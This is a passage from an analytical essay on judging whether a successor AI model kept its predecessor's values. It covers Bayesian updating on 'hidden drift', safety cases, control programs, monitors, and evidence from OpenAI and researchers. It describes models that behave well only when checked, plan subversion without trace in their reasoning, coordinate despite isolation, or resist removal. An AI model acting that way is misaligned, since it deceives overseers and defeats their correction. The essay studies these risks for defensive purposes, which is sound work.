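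A simple version would help in situation 8. Suppose a small program controls all dangerous actions and carries one out only if the user is authorized. The successor can request such an action but can't perform it alone. Engineers could prove facts about this program much as they do about a division circuit, without understanding the successor. Even if the successor's values had drifted, its request in situation 8 would have no effect. For a developer who mainly wants to prevent harm, this may be better than evidence that the values are unchanged.

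The approach works best when a person can list the dangerous actions and those actions can happen only through the control program. It is much harder to apply to a system that gives advice or writes software, because the harm may depend on what people later do with its output. To forbid every harmful effect of advice, a specification would have to define harm, and the world model would have to predict how people respond.

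The main objection is that the world model may leave out the unforeseen situation. Before OpenAI's July 2026 exercises, someone could have validly proved that no agent could coordinate with another, using a world model that assumed perfect isolation. The agents would still have found a way to communicate, because that assumption was false. Engineers who verify a circuit face a milder version of this problem, since a proof about the design doesn't cover an overheated chip.

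Supporters can reply that a world model needn't be exact, because it can allow for a wide range of possibilities and the proof then covers all of them. A monitor can also compare the model's predictions with what happens and stop the system when they diverge. Such a monitor might have stopped the July exercises when messages began to pass between agents that were modeled as isolated, but only if the monitor recorded that traffic. The more possibilities the world model allows, the harder it is to prove that a useful system is safe in all of them.

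## How much confidence can the different kinds of evidence support together?

A developer who can't prove that the successor kept its predecessor's values may still have test results, training records, some knowledge of the network's internals and proofs about parts of it. None of these proves what the successor would do in situation 8, the risky and unauthorized request that nobody checks. Together they may justify a good deal of confidence, and probability theory offers a way to calculate how much.

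### Six matches and three hypotheses

Suppose a developer starts with three hypotheses about the successor. It may be an exact copy, acting as the predecessor does in all eight situations. Its policy may be random, with a coin toss deciding its action in each situation. Or it may have hidden drift, meaning that it matches the predecessor in the six tested situations and does the opposite in situations 7 and 8. The starting probabilities in the table are invented.

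| Hypothesis | Probability before the tests | Chance of six matches | Probability after six matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 85% | 1 | 94.3% |
| Random policy | 10% | 1/64 | 0.2% |
| Hidden drift | 5% | 1 | 5.5% |

The developer calculates the last column by multiplying the two columns before it, which gives 85%, 0.16% and 5%, and dividing each product by their total, 90.16%.

The chance that the successor refuses in situation 8 rises from 90% to 94.4%, whereas under the uniform distribution no test could have changed it. As in the earlier example of a successor that agrees only until condition C, the whole gain comes from nearly eliminating another possibility, in this case the random policy. The odds of an exact copy against hidden drift stay at 17 to 1. Hidden drift becomes slightly more likely, because it takes a share of the probability that the random policy loses. More tests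 of the same kind would push its probability toward 5.6%.

### Findings that could lower the 5.5%

A finding lowers the probability of hidden drift only if it is less likely when hidden drift exists than when the successor is an exact copy. The ratio of those two probabilities, called the likelihood ratio, measures how strongly the finding favors one possibility over the other.

Suppose the developer obtains three findings. A search of the training records finds no case where the successor was rewarded for breaking a rule while nobody checked. A comparison of the two models' activations shows no change connected with checking. A verifier proves that, in the network's last few layers, information about checking can't turn a refusal into compliance. The probabilities below are invented because nobody has measured the real ones.

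| Finding | Chance if exact copy | Chance if hidden drift | Likelihood ratio | Odds of copy against hidden drift | Probability of hidden drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six matches | 100% | 100% | 1 | 17 to 1 | 5.6% |
| Clean training records | 80% | 40% | 2 | 34 to 1 | 2.9% |
| No internal difference | 90% | 30% | 3 | 102 to 1 | 1.0% |
| Partial proof | 50% | 10% | 5 | 510 to 1 | 0.2% |

The last column leaves out the random policy, which hardly matters by this point. The partial proof doesn't rule out hidden drift because the drift could be in earlier layers, which the proof doesn't cover.

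A careless search of the records would find nothing wrong whatever the truth was, so its likelihood ratio would be close to 1 and it would provide almost no evidence. A check can lower the probability of hidden drift only if a different result would have raised it. By these figures, the internal comparison finds a difference 10% of the time for a copy and 70% of the time with hidden drift. If it had found one, the odds against hidden drift would have fallen from 34 to 1 to about 5 to 1, raising the probability of hidden drift to 17%.

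The starting probabilities also matter. A more worried developer might begin with 40% for an exact copy, 50% for hidden drift and 10% for a random policy. The same findings would leave this developer with a 4% probability of hidden drift, twenty times the earlier figure. Two people can therefore agree about all the evidence and still disagree about whether to release the model.

### Two findings that rest on one assumption

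Multiplying the three ratios in the table assumed that the findings were independent. But suppose the internal comparison and the partial proof both rely on the same label. Researchers found a direction in the network's activations that seems to represent "somebody is checking", and both methods examine only that direction. If the label is wrong, both will give the same results as they would for an exact copy, even if hidden drift exists.

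Say there is a 20% chance that the label is wrong. For an exact copy, the chance of getting both findings is still 90% × 50% = 45%. With hidden drift, it is

80% × (30% × 10%) + 20% × 45% = 11.4%.

The combined ratio is 45/11.4, or about 4, instead of the 3 × 5 = 15 implied by the table. The probability of hidden drift is therefore about 0.7% instead of 0.2%. A developer who adjusted each finding separately for a possible wrong label and then multiplied the ratios would get about 6, which is still too high because a wrong label undermines both findings at once.

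However many further findings rely on this label, their combined ratio can't exceed 1/0.2 = 5. To get a higher ratio, the developer has to check the label itself or find evidence that doesn't use it.

Real assessments face the same difficulty. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, describes OpenAI's November 2026 agreement to let four outside organizations examine its models and training. One of them, Apollo Research, will assess whether models could covertly work against their developers by examining four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during OpenAI's internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Another, Goodfire, will analyze the models' internals.

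This mixture of evidence is sensible because a review of what training rewarded can reveal problems that no test would. But the four claims aren't independent. If a model can plan subversion without leaving any trace in its reasoning, investigators are more likely to miss an attempt in tests and in internal use, so finding none in either would be weaker evidence. The claim about detectability therefore deserves the most scrutiny.

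### Confidence from removing doubts

Safety engineers can judge evidence without inventing probabilities by using "eliminative argumentation", which John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein of the Software Engineering Institute developed in the 2010s. The idea, which goes back to Francis Bacon, is that confidence in a claim grows as people find specific reasons to doubt it and remove them, so repeating a success that removes no doubt adds no confidence.

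One way to classify doubts is by the part of an argument they attack. For example, an argument might use the six matches as evidence that the successor refuses every risky request from an unauthorized user.

- The claim itself may be false, for example because the successor refuses only when somebody checks.
- The evidence may be wrong, for example because the program that scored the tests counted a partly helpful answer as a refusal.
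- The evidence may be right and still not support the claim, for example because the requests customers make are unlike the ones in the tests.

The developer looks for evidence against each doubt. Having people reread a sample of the answers can remove the doubt about scoring, and comparing the requests with customer logs can reduce the doubt about the requests. If both doubts are removed and the doubt about checking remains, the developer has removed two doubts out of three. This count is a record of what remains open, and Goodenough and his colleagues do not treat it as a 67% probability. If somebody thinks of a fourth doubt, the count becomes two out of four, although nothing about the successor has changed.

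For an AI succession, counting doubts makes it clear that another 3,000 matches are not progress on the doubt about checking. But a plain count gives a trivial doubt the same weight as a serious one.

The more serious limit is that evidence can only remove doubts that someone has already listed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports failures that the company's existing tests missed, which appeared when a few employees began using a model trained for long tasks that year. The company paused access, turned the failures into new tests and improved its monitoring before letting people use the model again. Discovering new doubts through failures is acceptable when the failures are small.

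A developer can try to estimate how many doubts it has failed to list. Suppose two teams work separately, one listing 20 doubts and the other 15, with 12 on both lists. The first team found 12 of the second team's 15, or 80%. If it found 80% of all doubts, there are 25, and the two lists together contain 23 of them, so about two are missing. Biologists estimate animal populations this way. The estimate of missing doubts is probably too low, because some doubts are hard for everyone to think of and the teams are likely to have similar training. For example, before July 2026, two such teams could easily both have left out a message board full of other agents.

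### What OpenAI asks a safety case to contain

Industries such as aviation and nuclear power collect this kind of reasoning in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets out four ways to argue that an AI system won't cause a catastrophe: it is unable to, control measures would stop it, it could but can be trusted not to, or credible AI advisers vouch for it. Value drift weakens the argument from trust most, while an argument from inability or control can hold even if the successor's values have changed.

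OpenAI published guidelines for such arguments on September 28, 2026, the day news broke that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

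The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes many of the measures, and thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* lists the headings. Some of the measures call for more tests, but many rely on other things.

| What the developer does | What the argument then rests on |
|---|---|
| Runs alignment tests and worst-case stress tests, and tracks whether the model recognizes them | The model's outputs on test inputs |
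| Reviews the training data and the programs that score the model, and studies earlier runs | Training records |
| Keeps automated scorers from seeing the model's step-by-step reasoning | A fact about the training method |
| Isolates the model from other systems, and attacks the isolation to find gaps | The structure around the model |
| Monitors the run live, with automatic pauses and records nobody can alter | Behavior during training |
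| Collects dissents, and gets approval from the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist | Human judgment |

The review of training data and scorers is most relevant to situation 8. Reviewers could find that every risky request in training had a checker, or that a scorer rewarded using forbidden passwords, and developers could correct either problem before it affected the successor. The dissents are a kind of eliminative argument, in which people imagine beforehand that the run has gone wrong and explain why.

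However, the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the model's later use inside and outside the company. A developer could meet them and show that a training run is unlikely to do harm without showing that the resulting model has its predecessor's values. thezvi thinks the list would be a great improvement if OpenAI fully carried it out, but would still not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He also worries about relying on any list of risks, which is the problem of unlisted doubts again.

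By November OpenAI was using safety cases. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so during training it depends heavily on isolation and monitoring. Alignment matters more as a model gains wider access in deployment. The safety argument therefore depends most on the model's values in deployment, when the model meets the widest variety of situations.

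OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, from December 2026, acknowledges that nobody can put a model in every possible environment and that how well measurements carry over to unfamiliar situations is a central research question. It reports that models that often reasoned about what a test was looking for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, although one might expect them to behave better when they know they're being tested. Models that scored better on the test still tended to do better in real use, so the tests were useful for ranking models even when they gave the wrong rate of respecting warnings. OpenAI also warns that evidence good enough for one generation may not be enough for the next.

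### Generalization without room for mistakes

Some situations are missing from the tests because testing them would be too dangerous. In an essay on giving AI systems safe motivations, Carlsmith considers a system that has a real opportunity to escape human control and that people are relying on to refuse. Developers can't check that it will refuse without giving it the opportunity, and if it takes it, they can't correct the mistake and try again. They therefore have to train and test the system on safe inputs and rely on its safe behavior carrying over to dangerous ones, a problem he calls "generalization without room for mistakes".

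This only partly overlaps with the problem of unanticipated situations, because developers may be able to describe a dangerous opportunity in full detail and still be unable to offer it. By contrast, they could stage a harmless version of situation 8 now that they have thought of it.

Carlsmith doesn't consider the problem hopeless in itself. He is confident that his best friend wouldn't kill him given the chance, even though the friend has never had the chance, and engineers landed people on the moon at the first attempt. The system also has to behave safely only on the dangerous inputs it will actually meet, which is much less than all possible ones. But he lists five things that make the problem harder for advanced AI:

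1. People may be unable to tell whether the system behaved well even on safe inputs.
2. They may be able to tell, yet fail to make it behave well.
3. They can't obtain some inputs, such as a world in which someone has already cured cancer.
4. The system may actively work against their efforts.
5. They don't understand how it works inside.

A system working against its developers will try to produce the same findings as an exact copy, which pushes the likelihood ratios toward 1.

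In Carlsmith's strategy, researchers first get the system to follow instructions on safe inputs and make sure that it isn't faking this. They then need to find out whether something about dangerous inputs would break the habit. This is easier to study in a system that isn't hiding anything, because they can look at similar changes from one set of safe inputs to another. The instructions also have to forbid the dangerous behavior, which he thinks is comparatively easy.

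He groups the tools for this into two categories, behavioral science and transparency tools. In behavioral science, researchers study what systems do. They can run one system through a huge number of slightly different situations, isolate what triggers a bad action, and watch how this changes during training, which no psychologist can do with a person. Transparency tools give access to the reasoning inside a system. They include interpretability, building agents from parts that communicate in ways people can read, and replacing today's networks with a more understandable kind of AI. He leaves open whether the two together would be enough, and expects that much of the necessary research would need AI labor.

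His optimism about behavioral science seems reasonable for conditions that researchers can vary. But a person or an AI system has to generate the variations, and Carlsmith notes that fewer of them are safe to try as systems become more capable.

### Acting on the most cautious plausible hypothesis

A developer may not have to decide whether hidden drift exists. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose a safeguard that blocks an action if any plausible hypothesis predicts too high a chance of harm. They compare it to a committee of wise people, one of whom has the right theory, though nobody knows which one. A majority vote could overrule that member. If the committee acts on any member's highest estimate of the chance of harm, the true chance can't be higher than that.

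The method drops the least credible hypotheses. It keeps a hypothesis as plausible if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that hypothesis and all more probable ones. Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is smaller than δ times the true hypothesis's starting probability, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true chance of harm never exceeds the highest estimate among the plausible hypotheses. This holds even if the data are not independent draws from one population.

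With α at 0.1%, the method still counts hidden drift as plausible after six matches, because its probability is 5.5%. Under hidden drift, the successor is certain to comply in situation 8, so the bound on harm there is 100%, while an average over the hypotheses gives 5.6%. A safeguard that blocks anything above 10% would stop the successor from handling the request alone if it used the bound, but not if it used the average. If hidden drift is true, its starting probability of 5% means that the bound holds with a probability of about 98%.

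The drawback is excessive caution. After the three favorable findings, hidden drift still has a probability of 0.2%, so the bound remains 100%. Raising α to 1% would remove hidden drift from the plausible set, but would also lower the guarantee from 98% to about 80%. In a simulation by Bengio and colleagues, an agent chose among ten actions, and an episode ended in an explosion if a reward was too high. With α close to 0, the safeguard rejected nearly everything, so explosions and rewards were both rare, whereas with α close to 1 it rejected little and explosions were frequent.

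The method is attractive because it can handle hypotheses that existing evidence cannot distinguish. Bengio and colleagues give the example of "harm occurred" and "someone recorded harm", which make the same predictions as long as the recording works, so no amount of data from that period favors either one. A cautious system keeps both in its plausible set, so it can avoid tampering with the records even though no tampering has happened yet. Similarly, "agrees" and "agrees until C" make the same predictions until C.

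But the guarantee requires the true hypothesis to be on the list with a probability above zero, so the method can't detect a danger that none of the listed hypotheses includes. Bengio and colleagues recognize that a complete theory of the world is too much to ask for, and suggest looking for bounds that need only partial explanations, like people's accounts of what might go wrong. They also leave open how to define harm and how to do the calculations for a real system.

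### How low a probability is low enough?

Whether 5.5% or 0.2% is acceptable depends on what the developer stands to gain and lose. Suppose replacing the predecessor brings a benefit B if the successor is faithful and a loss L if it has drifted. The replacement is worth making, on average, if the probability of drift is below

B / (B + L).

If the loss is nine times the benefit, this threshold is 10%, and the six matches are enough. If it is 999 times the benefit, the threshold is 0.1%, and even adding the three extra findings is not enough.

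People trust each other on much less formal evidence. A hospital lets a surgeon operate after examinations and years of supervised practice, without proof of how the surgeon will act in a new kind of emergency. It relies on what surgeons have in common, and it can suspend one who turns out to be dangerous. Engineers usually require more evidence for machines whose failure would be worse, so an aircraft has to meet a far stricter standard than a toaster. Advanced AI differs from the surgeon in several ways that affect how much evidence is needed.

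If a developer can notice a bad successor within a day and restore the old one, the loss L is a day's damage. If the damage is permanent, or the successor can prevent its own removal, L includes all the damage that follows. A reversible release also makes evidence safer to gather, because a small trial can reveal drift before the loss is large.

Scale multiplies both benefits and losses, so it may not change the threshold by itself. It matters more when failures happen together. Suppose a company employs 1,000 people, each with an independent 0.2% chance of being seriously dishonest. It should expect about two dishonest employees and has an 86% chance of having at least one, but honest colleagues would far outnumber them. If the company instead runs 1,000 copies of one successor with a 0.2% chance of hidden drift, the expected number is also two, but there is a 99.8% chance that no copies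 have drifted and a 0.2% chance that all 1,000 have. In the second case, no honest copy would be left to report the others. If a thousand simultaneous failures do more than a thousand times the damage of one, the copies need a lower threshold than the people.

Identical copies also have an advantage over surgeons, because whatever the developer learns about one copy's weights is true of them all, and one correction fixes them all.

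### Are ordinary standards of evidence enough?

One view is that the standards people already use for new technology are enough, and that a successor should be judged by whether it is riskier than the alternative. Requiring certainty would rule out every successor, and also rule out keeping the predecessor, which meets unfamiliar situations too as the world changes. AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* comes close to this position, although it discusses engineering rather than induction. It argues that known control methods would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, and expresses cautious optimism that control can keep pace with capability if companies and governments invest in it. It treats the problem as unsolved and calls for standards for how AI companies govern themselves.

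Others think AI needs a much stricter standard. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned and called for the rigor applied to nuclear plants, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He blames a culture of racing from one launch to the next more than any missing rule. This side also has an argument from induction. Ordinary standards work partly because people learn from failures which kinds of evidence to trust, as in aviation, which has a long history of accident investigations. If the first serious failure of an AI system could leave no chance to learn from it, developers will have to prevent that failure without such a record.

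Carlsmith separates two standards that this dispute tends to confuse. The first is to understand an AI system about as well as we understand people we trust. He thinks developers may meet this standard fairly soon for systems of comparable ability, because they can test an AI far more thoroughly than anyone tests a person. The second, which he thinks is the one that matters, is to understand the system well enough to give it an option that would be catastrophic if taken. We might not trust any human with such an option either.

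Much of the disagreement is about L, so the two sides could use the same rules of inference and still disagree. People who expect mistakes to be local and reversible can accept the evidence that developers now collect, while people who expect some mistakes to be permanent can't. Courts similarly require stronger proof for a criminal conviction than for a civil claim.

With a very low threshold, the chance of an error in the safety case itself also matters, and more evidence of the usual kind doesn't remove it. Suppose a safety case puts the probability of hidden drift at 0.001%, but there is a 1% chance that the case contains a serious error, and if it does, the probability is back at 5.5%. The overall probability is then about 0.056%, more than fifty times the safety case's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possible error. In its sketches of safety cases for more dangerous models,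 Anthropic also considers a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety probably infeasible. It aims for an argument that other people can check, ideally one that bounds the probability of catastrophe. When the threshold is this low, outside checking helps more than another favorable finding because it reduces the chance of an undetected error.

A developer can also reduce the loss that hidden drift would cause. If a control program outside the model stops the model from taking dangerous actions without a person's approval, that loss might fall from 999 times the benefit to nine times. The acceptable probability of drift would then rise from 0.1% to 10%, and the developer could release the successor on the evidence it already has. The approval step also turns situation 8 into situation 6, as long as customers don't switch it off.
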